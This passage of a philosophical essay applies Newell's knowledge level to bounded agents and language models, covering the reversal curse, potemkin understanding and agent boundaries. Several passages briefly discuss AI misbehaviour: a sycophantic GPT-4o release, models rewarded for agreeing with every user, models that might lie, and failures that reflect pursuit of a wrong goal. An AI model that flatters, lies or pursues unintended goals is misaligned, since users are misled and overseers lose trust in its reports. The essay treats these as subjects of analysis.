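People have rough versions of both theories about other people. They know that some inferences are easier than others, and that a person can have two beliefs without thinking of them at the same time. In one of Cherniak's examples, a man believes that the landlord will be angry if he plays the trumpet. If he has this in mind and notices that he is playing the trumpet, he will almost certainly conclude that the landlord will be angry. If he isn't thinking about the landlord, he may well keep playing.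 Cherniak judges this lapse much less severely than failing to draw the conclusion with both beliefs in mind, and an observer can often find out which lapse it is by mentioning the landlord.

Cherniak gives another reason not to expect even careful people to make every useful inference. Trying to make them all would be irrational, because the time would be better used for something else. For example, the pupil who stops dividing after a minute may have other questions to answer.

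For people, his condition works better than closure because we already know so much about what people find difficult. With an unfamiliar system, the observer has to learn what is difficult for it, and his own sense of difficulty may mislead him. For example, a pocket calculator does 23 divisions instantly but cannot draw any conclusion about a landlord.

### Putting a limited planner into the model

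An observer who ignores an agent's limits makes worse mistakes when he infers its goals than when he predicts its actions. The traveler with 20 minutes, for example, overlooked the route by tram and bus and took a taxi. Suppose an observer knows about that route and that she wants to be on time, but thinks it equally likely that she does or doesn't want to keep the cost to $5. If he assumes that she considers every route, he will conclude from the taxi ride that she doesn't care about the $5 limit, because the other route would have served both goals.

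Now suppose he allows a 0.6 chance that she missed the route. If she has both goals and missed the route, the goals conflict, and he gives her an even chance of taking the taxi. Her overall probability of taking it is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If she only wants to be on time, she takes the taxi whenever she misses the route and half the time when she sees it, so the probability is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The probability that she cares about the money falls from 0.5 to 0.3 / 1.1, or about 0.27, instead of to zero.

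Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built an observer that allows for such limits. One test problem is a maze with locked doors, single-use keys, and three gems of different colors. In one run the agent wants the blue gem. It uses its first key on a door that brings it closer, without realizing that it needs to collect two other keys, and fails. An observer that assumed perfect planning would have to conclude that the agent had never wanted the blue gem.

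In their model, the agent searches for a plan by examining possible future states one by one, and stops after a random number of them. It then carries out the most promising partial plan, and searches again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. With the settings used in most of their accuracy tests, the agent examines 38 states per search on average. By my calculation, it has about a 72% chance of examining at least 20 states and a 4% chance of reaching 100. It can therefore usually see a short way ahead, but sometimes walks into a dead end that a longer search would have revealed. The observer works backwards from the agent's path, looking for goals and partial plans that would have produced it.

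The researchers compared the model's guesses with those of eight people who watched ten paths, six of them inefficient or failed. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a rival model that assumed the agent always knows the best course but sometimes takes a wrong step at random. On one path, the agent turned back to fetch a second key. People took this as a sign that it wanted the blue gem, but the rival model still rated the yellow gem as more likely because it treated turning back as the correction of a random mistake.

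Eight people is a very small sample, and agreeing with them doesn't make the model right. But these agents had real goals, unlike the triangle in the food truck experiment, so the researchers could also check the model's accuracy. The best test used paths made by five people, whose way of planning nobody had programmed. Three quarters of the way along a path, the model's top guess was right 79% of the time in the maze, which had three possible goals, and 73% of the time in a task where people stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When the paths came from a simulated agent that gave up searching much sooner, accuracy in the maze was only 53%. The researchers attribute part of the drop to the agent's behavior, which was so erratic that it revealed little about its goal.

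The researchers name the observer's short list of possible goals as a limitation. Another is that the modeled agent plans from the true state of the maze, so the model can explain a wasted key only as a failure to look far enough ahead. Someone who had never been told that a key works only once would waste it in the same way. Newell distinguishes between lacking knowledge and failing to retrieve it in time, and the path alone can't show which one happened. Giving the agent longer to think might, because extra time would help only someone who had looked too briefly.

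### How close Soar comes to the ideal

Newell, Paul Rosenbloom and John Laird later used the knowledge level as the standard for judging Soar, a general design for intelligent programs that they had developed together. *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar* (Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird, 1989) describes a system as intelligent to the degree that it approximates a knowledge-level system. A perfectly intelligent system would apply all its knowledge to every goal, which no physical system with a lot of knowledge and little time can do.

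They have to treat generality, the range of goals and knowledge a system can have, separately from intelligence, because a system that knows very little can easily use everything it knows. McCarthy's thermostat, which has three beliefs and one goal, always uses all its knowledge, so it is perfectly intelligent by this standard.

Soar keeps its long-term knowledge as rules that put information into a working memory whenever their conditions match what is already there. When the rules don't settle what to do next, Soar makes settling it a new goal. It stores the outcome as a new rule so that it can act at once in a similar situation. This process, called chunking, is Soar's only way of learning. Dietterich says that chunking alone produces only symbol-level learning, like the stacking program's, because it saves the results of computations that Soar could have repeated. To gain knowledge, Soar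 must also take in information from outside.

Rosenbloom and colleagues judged this design adequate for knowledge of how to act, which it was partly meant to support, but found significant open questions about how well it handles knowledge of past events and of facts.

One example shows how a system can store a fact and still be unable to use it. Soar has to learn pairs of nonsense words, so that when it sees "gaf" it answers "bej". To store the pair, it first has to find "bej" in its memory using the letter "b". Chunking includes in the new rule whatever Soar used to get the result, so the rule in effect gives "bej" as the answer to "gaf" only if a "b" is present. When Soar sees "gaf" alone, the rule doesn't apply. The researchers' solution is to have Soar store a partial description of the answer, such as "it begins with *b*", and use that to look up the whole word.

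The assessment is a judgment about the design, without a score, so it can't show whether Soar comes closer to the ideal than another program does. The researchers also left open how Soar's way of making decisions approximates the principle of rationality when time and memory are limited, which they called the most important missing part. An observer would need that part most to predict Soar's behavior.

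### Giving a language model more time

Language models now make it easy to vary how much a system computes before it acts. Many write out pages of reasoning before they answer, and a user can often limit the length. An observer can ask a model the same questions under several limits and see what knowledge it shows when it computes more.

Suppose he gets these results, which I have made up:

| | 500 words of working | 5,000 words | 50,000 words |
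|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | wrong | right | right |
| Question B | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Question C | right | wrong | wrong |

Question A is like the case of the pupil and 8,051, in that the model had the knowledge it needed but took a while to produce the answer. On question B, it may lack the knowledge, or it may need 500,000 words to reach the answer. Dietterich would settle this by reading the program, but nobody can just look at a network's weights and tell what it would say after another hundred pages.

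Question C is harder to describe. More time doesn't hurt the pupil, because each division rules something out for good. But a model that writes out its working continues from its own earlier sentences, so a mistake on page two can lead it to a wrong answer when it would have been right if it had stopped after page one.

Dietterich's definition assumes that extra computation can only help, and he states it in two ways that conflict when extra computation hurts. He ascribes knowledge according to what a system would do if it had unlimited resources before acting. By that statement, if the model goes on giving the wrong answer to question C however long it runs, it doesn't know the answer. But he also says that to show that a program lacks some knowledge, one must show that it will never act as if it has that knowledge, whatever resources it gets. The model acted as if it knew the answer after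 500 words, so nobody can show that it lacks that knowledge. In such cases, the observer has to choose between the two statements.

Assuming the model has unlimited resources gives an odd result for question C. An observer who wants to predict the model's answers after 500 words would have to say that it doesn't know something it reliably gets right at that length. If the answer keeps changing as the working gets longer, there may be no final answer on which to base a claim about what the model knows.

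An observer is too generous if he credits a model with knowing an answer whenever it gets the question right under at least one limit. Suppose each question has four possible answers, the model guesses at random each time, and the observer tries ten limits. The chance that the model gets a given question right at least once is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%, so the observer would conclude that it knows almost all the answers. He can guard against this by using some of the questions to choose one limit and then testing the model under that limit on the rest.

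Randomness raises another difficulty for Dietterich's definition, because he counts any genuine source of chance in a system as an outside input. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. If a model reaches the right answer in one run out of ten, the definition leaves unclear whether the answer came from the model's own resources or from chance.

To predict behavior, it makes sense to include the limit in the ascription. The observer would say that the model knows the answer to question C *when it has 500 words to work in*, just as the pupil knows whether 8,047 is prime when she has a minute. This is one of Newell's mixed descriptions. It is less simple than a pure knowledge-level description, and the observer has to test each limit he cares about, but it doesn't credit the model with answers it won't give.

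A model may answer wrongly for reasons other than a lack of time. If a question has three steps, the observer can also ask for each step separately. Suppose the model gets each step right 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, it should get the whole question right about 73% of the time. If it gets only 40% right, it has trouble putting the steps together, and more time may help, just as a reminder about the landlord may help the trumpet player. If more time doesn't help, the model may lack the skill of combining steps. Or the observer may have been wrong about the goal, and the model isn't trying to get the answer right.

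## Handling behavior that is inconsistent

The pupil who called 8,051 a prime number needed about three more minutes to get the answer right. More time wouldn't help a man who moves his drinking glasses to a new cupboard on Sunday and keeps going to the old one. All week he tells guests to look in the new cupboard, but he opens the old one when he wants a glass himself. He isn't in a hurry in either case, and opening the right cupboard takes no longer than opening the wrong one.

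The observer can't find one description that fits the man's behavior over the whole week. If he knows that the glasses are in the new cupboard and wants one, the principle of rationality predicts that he will open the new cupboard. If he thinks they are still in the old one and wants to help his guests, it predicts that he will send them there. The observer would have to change the ascription every time the man switches from directing guests to getting a glass himself.

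Ascribing both beliefs doesn't help, because each supports a different action, as with Garfield and the unplugged refrigerator. Newell's assumption that agents know everything that follows from what they know makes the problem worse, because in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. If the glasses are in the new cupboard, then either they are there or the moon is made of cheese. If they are also *not* in the new cupboard, it follows that the moon is made of cheese. Any other statement follows in the same way, so the man would know every statement, including that every action leads to his goal.

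### What the observer can change

The observer could withdraw the ascription and say that the man doesn't know where the glasses are. This would explain the wrong door, but it would also mean that every correct answer he gives a guest is a coincidence.

The observer could weaken the ascribed belief and say that the man is only 70% sure the glasses are in the new cupboard. But someone who is 70% sure does best to try that cupboard every time. If the observer supposes instead that the man picks each cupboard as often as his confidence suggests, the man should also misdirect three guests in ten, yet he makes mistakes only when he opens a cupboard himself. The idea that he knows where the glasses are and makes random errors fails for the same reason, though it would suit a man who occasionally opens the wrong door while talking on the phone.

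The observer could also change the goal and suppose that the man likes looking at the old cupboard. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some goal will always fit the behavior, so the observer needs a reason to believe in this goal other than the behavior it explains.

Sometimes a different goal plausibly explains the inconsistency. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) asked 15 language models questions of the form "I believe that *p*. Do I believe that *p*?" The correct answer is always yes. When *p* was false, the models answered correctly 54.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% when the believer was "James" or "Mary" instead of "I". The models may have been worse at keeping track of the user's beliefs than of other people's. But developers also train models to correct false claims, so a model may have been responding to the claim instead of the question. The models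 date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are out of date, but either explanation could still account for them.

Finally, the observer can tie the ascription to an elicitation condition, the circumstances that call on the knowledge. Saying that the man knows where the glasses are when somebody asks him, but not when he reaches for a glass without thinking, fits his behavior over the whole week.

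### Stich's objection and Dennett's reply

If only rational agents have beliefs, the man seems to have no beliefs about his glasses, which is absurd. The philosopher Stephen Stich raised this kind of objection in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (1981). People contradict themselves and reason badly, and we describe these failures in terms of what they believe, so calling a man's beliefs inconsistent already assumes that he has them.

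Stich thought Dennett could take a hard line or a soft one. On the hard line, Dennett would keep the ideal of rationality and accept that his theory describes idealized agents, whose beliefs aren't quite what we ordinarily mean by beliefs. On the soft line, he would require only as much rationality as people actually have, but someone would have to find out how much that is before the theory could predict anything. Cherniak's condition, that a believer must make some of the useful inferences, is a soft line and has the same problem.

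Dennett replied the same year in *Making Sense of Ourselves*. He denied that by "rational" he had meant perfectly consistent or aware of every consequence. He also thought that descriptions of people's beliefs stop being exact when people make mistakes. For example, a boy at a lemonade stand charges 12 cents, accepts a quarter and hands back 11 cents. We can say he believes he gave the right change. He may also believe that 25 minus 12 is 11, or that the coins in his hand came to 13 cents, or he may not have thought about the sum at all. His behavior doesn't favor any of these explanations, and Dennett thought that there may be no fact about which one is true. To explain the mistake, an observer has to ask how the boy counts.

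This is a good answer for a slip. If a customer points out the mistake, the boy will probably look surprised and find the other two cents, so the rest of what we believed about him still predicts what he does. It is a weaker answer for the man with the glasses. He makes the same mistake every day in the same circumstances, and an observer who notices the pattern can predict it. There seems to be something definite to report about what he knows, even though it isn't a single consistent set of beliefs.

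### Recording what information is available for what

In *Fragmentation and Information Access* (2021), Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo argue that a list of the information an agent has isn't enough to predict its behavior, because the agent may be able to use a piece of information for one purpose but not another. They suggest recording which information is available for which purpose.

Someone asked for an English word that ends in "mt" may think for minutes without finding one, but if she is asked whether "dreamt" ends in "mt", she says yes at once. A list of what she knows about spelling would be the same in both cases. Under Elga and Rayo's proposal, the observer records that the information is available to her for checking a word but not for finding one. For the man with the glasses, the observer records that the new location is available to him when a guest asks where they are, and the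 old location when he reaches for them. Each entry is consistent on its own, so the observer can again apply the principle of rationality within it.

Newell would have put this at the symbol level, along with everything else about access. Elga and Rayo instead include access in the description of what the agent knows, but they describe it in terms of circumstances, not data structures.

The danger is that such a record can fit any behavior. An observer who adds an entry for everything the man does is just recording what happened. The proposal helps the observer only if a few entries cover many occasions, including some he hasn't seen yet.

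### Two hundred answers

Here is an invented case with numbers. A language model answers questions about 100 obscure authors, each of whom wrote one novel. When the observer names the author and asks for the novel, the model gets 96 of the 100 right. When he names the novel and asks for the author, it gets 31 right. He then counts how many of the 200 answers each ascription would have predicted wrongly:

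| Ascription | Author to novel | Novel to author | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It knows who wrote what | 4 | 69 | 73 |
| It does not know | 96 | 31 | 127 |
| It knows when given the author, and not when given the novel | 4 | 31 | 35 |

He might object that the first two rows are crude, since the model could know some of the facts and not others. But even if he saw all the answers before deciding, fact by fact, what the model knows, he would mispredict one answer for every fact it gets right in only one direction. The model gets at most 31 facts right in both directions, so it gets at least 65 of the 96 right in only one. A single stock of facts therefore mispredicts at least 65 answers, while the ascription with just two entries mispredicts 35.

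Random error doesn't explain the scores either. Suppose the model knows all 100 facts and makes mistakes at the same rate on every question. To make 73 mistakes in 200 questions, it would need an error rate of 36.5%, which would give about 63 or 64 right answers in each direction, with a standard deviation of about 5. The actual scores, 96 and 31, are both more than six standard deviations away.

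Suppose the observer tries a third wording, asking "Did this author write this novel?", or describing the plot and asking who wrote it. An observer who says that the model simply knows the facts predicts right answers here too, though he may be wrong. With the two-entry ascription, he can't predict either answer until he decides which of the two old questions the new one resembles, and his 200 answers don't help him decide.

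He must also be sure that both questions depend on the same fact. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes this point about experiments that swap the two halves of a sentence. A model that has learned that a certain pianist's favorite composer is Bach isn't inconsistent if it can't answer "Whose favorite composer is Bach?", because that question has thousands of correct answers. The invented case avoids this problem by giving each author one novel.

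### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found a much starker split in real models. They further trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on invented facts about fictitious celebrities. Thirty of the facts always had the description before the name, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", and each appeared in 30 paraphrases. The largest model then gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1% of the time. For another set of facts, trained with the name first, it was right 50.0% of the time when asked for the description and 0.0% when asked for the name.

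Weak knowledge doesn't explain this. A model that had half-learned the reverse direction should give the right name a higher probability than a random one, but on the facts trained with the name first, the model did not. The failure persisted when Berglund and colleagues tried other model sizes, another model family and a much larger dataset, and when they included other facts in both orders so that the model could pick up the pattern.

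They also tested GPT-4 on real people. Asked for a parent of each of 1,000 celebrities, it answered correctly 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When the researchers named the parent instead, it gave the celebrity for only 33% of those pairs, even though one right answer in ten tries counted as a success. Comparing the two percentages understates the gap, because the 33% is out of pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the other direction. The researchers considered whether a different goal might explain the gap. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid giving out information about individuals, and the model may have been declining to answer. So they tested the original Llama models, which had no such training, and found the same gap between the two directions.

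If the fact is in the prompt, though, GPT-4 reverses it easily. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, studied this difference using the same fictitious celebrities and a Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. When they put all the training sentences into the prompt, the model was almost perfect on the reversed questions. When they trained it on those sentences instead, it scored near zero at choosing the right name from four options, where guessing would give 25%. The trained model always chose names that had come at the end of a training sentence.

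In the 2025 study, the researchers also had a language model write rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of the training sentences, and added these to the training data. The trained model then scored almost as well on reversed questions as it did with the training sentences in its prompt. When the facts were part of a larger set of related facts, such as a made-up classification of animals, training on the original sentences alone gave better than chance results on reversals, possibly because the model could infer the answer from the other facts.

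Other researchers have since found further ways to train models on both directions. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed a small model's training data and raised its score on reversals from near zero to 50%. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined what happens inside small models when such repairs work. They trained the models to fill in hidden words as well as to continue sentences. The repair worked only if the hidden words sometimes included the name that the reversed question would ask for. The models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse were about as far apart as those of two separate facts, and a simple classifier had trouble distinguishing a fact paired with its reverse from a fact paired with some other fact. The researchers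 conclude that the models had probably stored two entries, although they tested only for simple relations between the two. If so, ascribing knowledge of each direction separately is more than a convenient way to describe those models, because a separate piece of training produced each one.

Large current models show a milder form of the problem. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They say a model *encodes* a fact if it usually completes it correctly after reading the passage that leads up to it, and *knows* the fact only if it usually answers all four test questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25 to 33% when they didn't reason first. When models could reason before answering, they recalled 40 to 65% of the facts that they had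 encoded but couldn't recall directly, so more time does reduce some of this inconsistency.

Calderon and colleagues' third wording gave the models a list of possible answers. Without a list, the models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, but with one, they recognized the right answer as easily in reverse. An observer who had seen only the first two wordings could have wrongly predicted that a list wouldn't help with reversed questions. The models resembled the woman who could check "dreamt" but couldn't find it. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) describes training a model to use this ability by proposing candidates and checking each one. This helped with reversals, but they remained hard when the model had to rely on what it had learned in training.

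### Defining a haiku and writing one

An examiner can usually judge whether a student understands haiku by asking her to define one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that this works because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will give the wrong definition and write the wrong poems, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out every misunderstanding a person is likely to have. If a machine can misunderstand in ways that people don't, it may pass the same test without being able to use the concept. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

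Researchers had seven models define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. When the models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time both when producing an example and when editing one so that it did or didn't fit the concept. They were wrong about 27% of the time when deciding whether a given example fit. The researchers report this last rate as 0.55 because they doubled it so that 1 would mean pure guessing.

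The researchers also measured how often models contradict themselves, which requires no answer key. They asked a model for an example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme, or for something that isn't one. Then, in a separate conversation, they asked the same model whether what it had written was an example of the concept. Overall, the two answers conflicted about 11% of the time. The rate was about 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers.

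The study is good evidence that an observer could infer less than he would expect from a correct definition given by one of these models. It is weaker evidence that no human behaves this way, because the researchers gave examples of mistakes they thought a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but didn't report giving people the same tasks. Plenty of people can define a sonnet and write a bad one. Some of the models' self-contradictions may also have been random slips, since the researchers checked each one only by comparing two answers.

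This is a problem for Newell's observer, who uses himself as the simulator. Because he could recognize a haiku if he could define one, he assumes the same of the model. Elga and Rayo's form of record stops him from assuming this automatically, since defining and using a concept are different purposes. The researchers also tried a harder test, which required a model to use a concept correctly as well as define it. Passing this test improved predictions of the model's later answers only modestly, so the observer may need more than one entry for "using" too.

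### Asking the same question thirty times

An observer who suspects random error can repeat the question. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this at least 30 times per question in most of their tests and split each model's errors into a systematic part, called bias, and a scattered part, called variance:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer to a question is yes, scored as 1, and no is scored as 0. A model that always outputs no has an average answer of 0, so its squared bias is 1 and its variance is 0. A model that outputs yes six times in ten has an average answer of 0.6. Its squared bias is 0.4² = 0.16 and its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which add up to 0.40, the proportion of times it is wrong. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It is 0 for the first model and 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.6 for the second.

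The researchers measured the scattered share of models' errors on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, using Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The share was larger when a model reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. The longer half was more scattered than the shorter half, although about equally accurate. This doesn't establish that long reasoning causes the scatter, since an early mistake could produce both. When the researchers raised the limit on how long a model could reason, the scatter fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

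Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share of their error due to variance, called error-incoherence, tended to rise with size, though the trend was noisy. This share can rise even when a model's answers vary less. For example, if squared bias falls from 0.16 to 0.04 and variance falls from 0.24 to 0.12, error-incoherence rises from 0.6 to 0.75.

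Averaging repeated answers removes random variation. With o4-mini, the variance of the average fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias did not change. So an observer can keep the ascription and add an error rate if the errors are mostly variance, but an error rate is not enough if they are mostly bias.

The researchers associate bias with consistent pursuit of the wrong goal, and conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail in ways that don't serve any stable goal. But a model with nothing wrong in its goals can also have a large bias, because it lacks a fact and always makes the same wrong guess. Their method also can't detect the inconsistency in the invented case. If that model gave the same 200 answers every time, its variance in both directions and its error-incoherence would all be zero. Repeating a question only tests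 whether the model answers that question consistently, so the observer has to reword it to test whether the model is consistent about the fact.

### Whether a language model ought to be consistent

An irrational agent falls short of standards that apply to it, while an *arational* thing has no such standards to meet. We mildly blame the man with the glasses because he ought to know better, but we don't blame a toaster, which is arational. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues ask in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024) which of these cases a language model resembles.

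Hofweber and colleagues argue that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas something a person merely imagines can be false without being defective. When developers train a network only to predict the next word of a large body of text, its internal states do their job if they predict the text well, whether or not they are true. People often contradict one another online, so learning this text faithfully wouldn't require the network to be consistent. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a network doesn't have beliefs in the full sense, and that norms of coherence don't apply to it.

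Developers then usually train the network further, for example by having people rate its answers. If the ratings reward truthfulness, Hofweber and colleagues argue, the network's internal states can acquire the function of being true. Two contradictory states can't both be true, so the network now ought to be consistent. They think the same could hold for a system connected to the world through cameras, or for one whose developers deliberately chose true text to train it on.

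They extend this to degrees of belief. To measure how strongly a model believes a statement, they ask it whether the statement is true, add up the probabilities it gives to all the ways of saying yes, and divide by the total for yes and no together. If yes gets 0.64, no gets 0.16 and evasive answers get the rest, the strength is 0.64 / 0.80 = 0.8. If the model's strength for the opposite statement is 0.6, the two add up to 1.4, although they should add up to 1.

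The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 why anyone who aims at truth should avoid incoherent beliefs, such as believing a statement with strength 0.8 and its negation with strength 0.6. Inaccuracy here is the squared distance from the truth, summed over both beliefs, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. The total is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40 if the statement is true and 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.80 if it is false. Strengths of 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1, give 0.32 and 0.72. They are closer to the truth either way, so a believer can see that the incoherent pair is worse without knowing whether the statement is true.

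Hofweber and colleagues raise many of the objections themselves. People who rate answers reward what they *think* is true, and they also reward answers for being helpful, concise or elegant. A model that agreed with every user might get good ratings while repeatedly contradicting itself. Even if training rewarded truthful answers, it takes a further step to conclude that the model's internal states have the function of being true, and Hofweber and colleagues say it is still unclear what that step requires. They also acknowledge that their measure of belief wouldn't work for a model that could lie, because it relies on the model's answers.

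Even if their conclusion were right, it would be of limited use to Newell's observer, who assumes rationality in order to predict what a system will do. He can't reliably predict that from a standard the system ought to meet but often doesn't. The standard matters more to developers, who have to decide whether a contradiction is a fault to repair.

Hofweber and colleagues concede that with current models nobody can easily tell whether a contradiction is a failure of rationality or a faithful copy of contradictory text. In related work, some of them trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text to control how incoherent it was. The model's probabilities followed the incoherence of the text, and they take this as largely favoring the view that rational norms affect models. But a model that had only learned to copy its text would give the same result, and by their own argument no norm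 of consistency would apply to it.

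## Applying the method to a trained network

The observer of the traveler could take for granted who the agent was and that she had a destination. An observer of a language model has to work out both the agent and its goals. The same network may answer a complaint, translate a poem and run a search program within one minute, so its goals are not obvious. The "it" in "it knows" could refer to the network, to the character in the chat, or to everything the developer has connected to them, and each choice leads to a different ascription.

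### Whether a network has a symbol level

Newell put the knowledge level immediately above the symbol level and assumed that every agent contains data structures and processes that select its actions. A trained network seems to have neither. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each unit multiplies the activation of every unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection, adds the products, and usually adjusts the total, for example by setting it to zero below a threshold. Suppose a unit has a threshold of 1 and two inputs with weights of 0.6. It responds when both inputs are on, because the total is 1.2, but not when only one is on, because the total is 0.6. The unit computes a logical "and", though nothing in it stands for "and". Because all the units do much the same calculation, what a network can do depends mostly on its weights.

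In one sense a network has a symbol level, because it runs as an ordinary program that stores lists of numbers and multiplies them. But replacing the weights of the earlier adding network with those of a network that subtracts changes what the network knows without changing the program. So the observer needs structures that stand for sums or for whatever else the network knows about.

In the 1980s, connectionists proposed networks as an alternative to the view that thinking is the manipulation of symbols. In *Connectionism and Information Processing Abstractions*, Chandrasekaran, Goel and Allemang (1988) granted that a network and a symbolic program can amount to different theories for simple problems, which are close to what the machinery does directly. For complex problems, they argued, a system's power comes more from the content of its representations than from the medium that holds them.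 If so, an observer can describe the content and leave out the medium, which is close to what Newell's knowledge level requires.

They also thought that designers would have to specify the content even for a system that learns, because someone would first have to program an architecture capable of learning it. They concluded that connectionism was only marginally relevant to most of the central issues of intelligence. These claims have not held up well. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) attributes the recent breakthroughs to increasing the size and training data of generic network architectures.

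Researchers can sometimes find the content in a network's activations. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, discuss an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a small language model on more than a million sequences of moves from randomly played games of Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs. The model learned to continue a game with legal moves. The researchers could read from the activations in its middle layers which of the 64 squares were black, white or empty. When they altered those activations to represent a different board, the model's predictions changed to match.

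Newell and Simon said that an expression designates an object if it lets the system behave in ways that depend on the object. The pattern of activations meets that definition, so this network does have something like a symbol level, produced by training rather than by design.

How far this extends to models of ordinary language is less clear. Yildirim and Paul point out that Othello is tiny and that each of its squares can have its own token, which is not how people write about the world. In a study of older language models, the similarities between their representations of colors had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the similarities that people see.

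Ku and colleagues organize the question using three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982. The computational level covers the problem a system solves and the ideal solution. For Marr's example, a cash register, this is arithmetic, which explains why the order of the items doesn't affect the total. The algorithmic level covers the representations and procedures that reach the solution, and the implementation level covers the physical parts. The computational level is the closest to Newell's knowledge level, but a cash register has no choice of actions and so doesn't need a goal. In older AI programs, people wrote the representations and procedures in advance. A language model learns its own, and researchers have to infer them from its errors and other behavior, as psychologists do with people.

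Newell's defense of failed predictions is weaker for a language model. When a knowledge-level prediction about a chess program failed, he could send the observer to the code. Nobody has a complete account of the level below the knowledge level in a language model, so the observer often can't use that level to find out whether the model lacked the knowledge or failed to access it.

Tsvetkov recounts that around 1990 several philosophers drew a stronger conclusion, that beliefs and desires don't correspond neatly to the computational states of networks. Others, following Dennett, replied that treating a network as a believer can still help predict its behavior. On this second view, Newell's observer can start work, because he begins from behavior.

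### Which system is the agent

Suppose a hotel runs a chat assistant named Clara on a network that it rents from a developer. The hotel's instructions, which the network receives ahead of every conversation, set the price of a room at $90 and allow $75 if a guest hesitates. The hotel has also connected Clara to its booking system and to a file of notes about returning guests. The observer can take any of these as the agent:

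| | The network alone | Clara in one conversation | Clara with bookings and notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | choose the next piece of a word | send a message | send a message, look up a room, book it, write a note |
| Knows French? | yes | yes | yes |
| Knows the price of a room? | no | yes | yes |
| Knows whether a room is free on Friday? | no | no | yes, by looking |
| Knows that Mrs. Ito asked for a foam pillow in May? | no | only if she mentions it | yes, if there is a note |

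An observer who treats the network as the agent can't predict that a guest will be quoted $90, because the same network may be used to teach chess on another website. If he treats Clara as the agent, he can predict both the price and the discount. But he still has to take the network into account, because Clara answers in French when a guest writes in French, though the hotel didn't teach her the language.

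He can also underestimate Clara. If the hotel tells her to discuss only the hotel, she will decline to suggest a chess move. An observer who saw only this would say that she knows no chess, but the instructions gave her a goal that keeps her from showing what she knows.

Dietterich defines a system as everything inside a boundary that the observer draws. If the boundary takes in the whole universe, no information can enter, so the system never gains knowledge. If it takes in only a small part, almost anything gains knowledge, even a simple memory unit, because its output depends on what somebody stored in it. Clara is somewhere in between. Talking to Mrs. Ito doesn't change the network's weights, so the network alone knows no more afterwards, but Clara with her notes does. No measurement would show which boundary is correct, so the observer should choose by asking whose actions he wants to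 predict.

Even a well-chosen character can lack knowledge that a person in its place would have. The cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan and his colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and answer yes-or-no questions about it. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. An observer can account for this by ascribing to the chatbot knowledge of its earlier answers and the goal of naming an object consistent with them. If he instead said that it knew which object it had in mind, he would expect the same name both times. That ascription becomes correct if the chatbot can write down an object in private notes before the game starts, as long as the observer counts the notes as part of the system.

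Some users ascribe much more to a language model than Newell's observer would. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) responds to the philosopher David Chalmers, who asked what we are talking to when we talk to a language model. Congdon describes users who believed they had "awakened" a lasting character in ChatGPT, with a name such as Aura or Nova, and who often thought it was conscious and had projects of its own. These reports multiplied after OpenAI released an unusually flattering version of GPT-4o in early 2025. Congdon finds the claims of awakening suspect, but thinks people who talk to ChatGPT or Claude do meet some partly persistent identity.

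Ascribing knowledge and goals to Aura can work well within limits. If she has told the user that she is writing a poem about the sea, the observer can predict that she will continue it when the user asks. The same prediction fails in a new conversation that has no access to the old one, even though the network is the same. Whether Aura is conscious makes no difference to the prediction in either case.

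### Whether it can want anything

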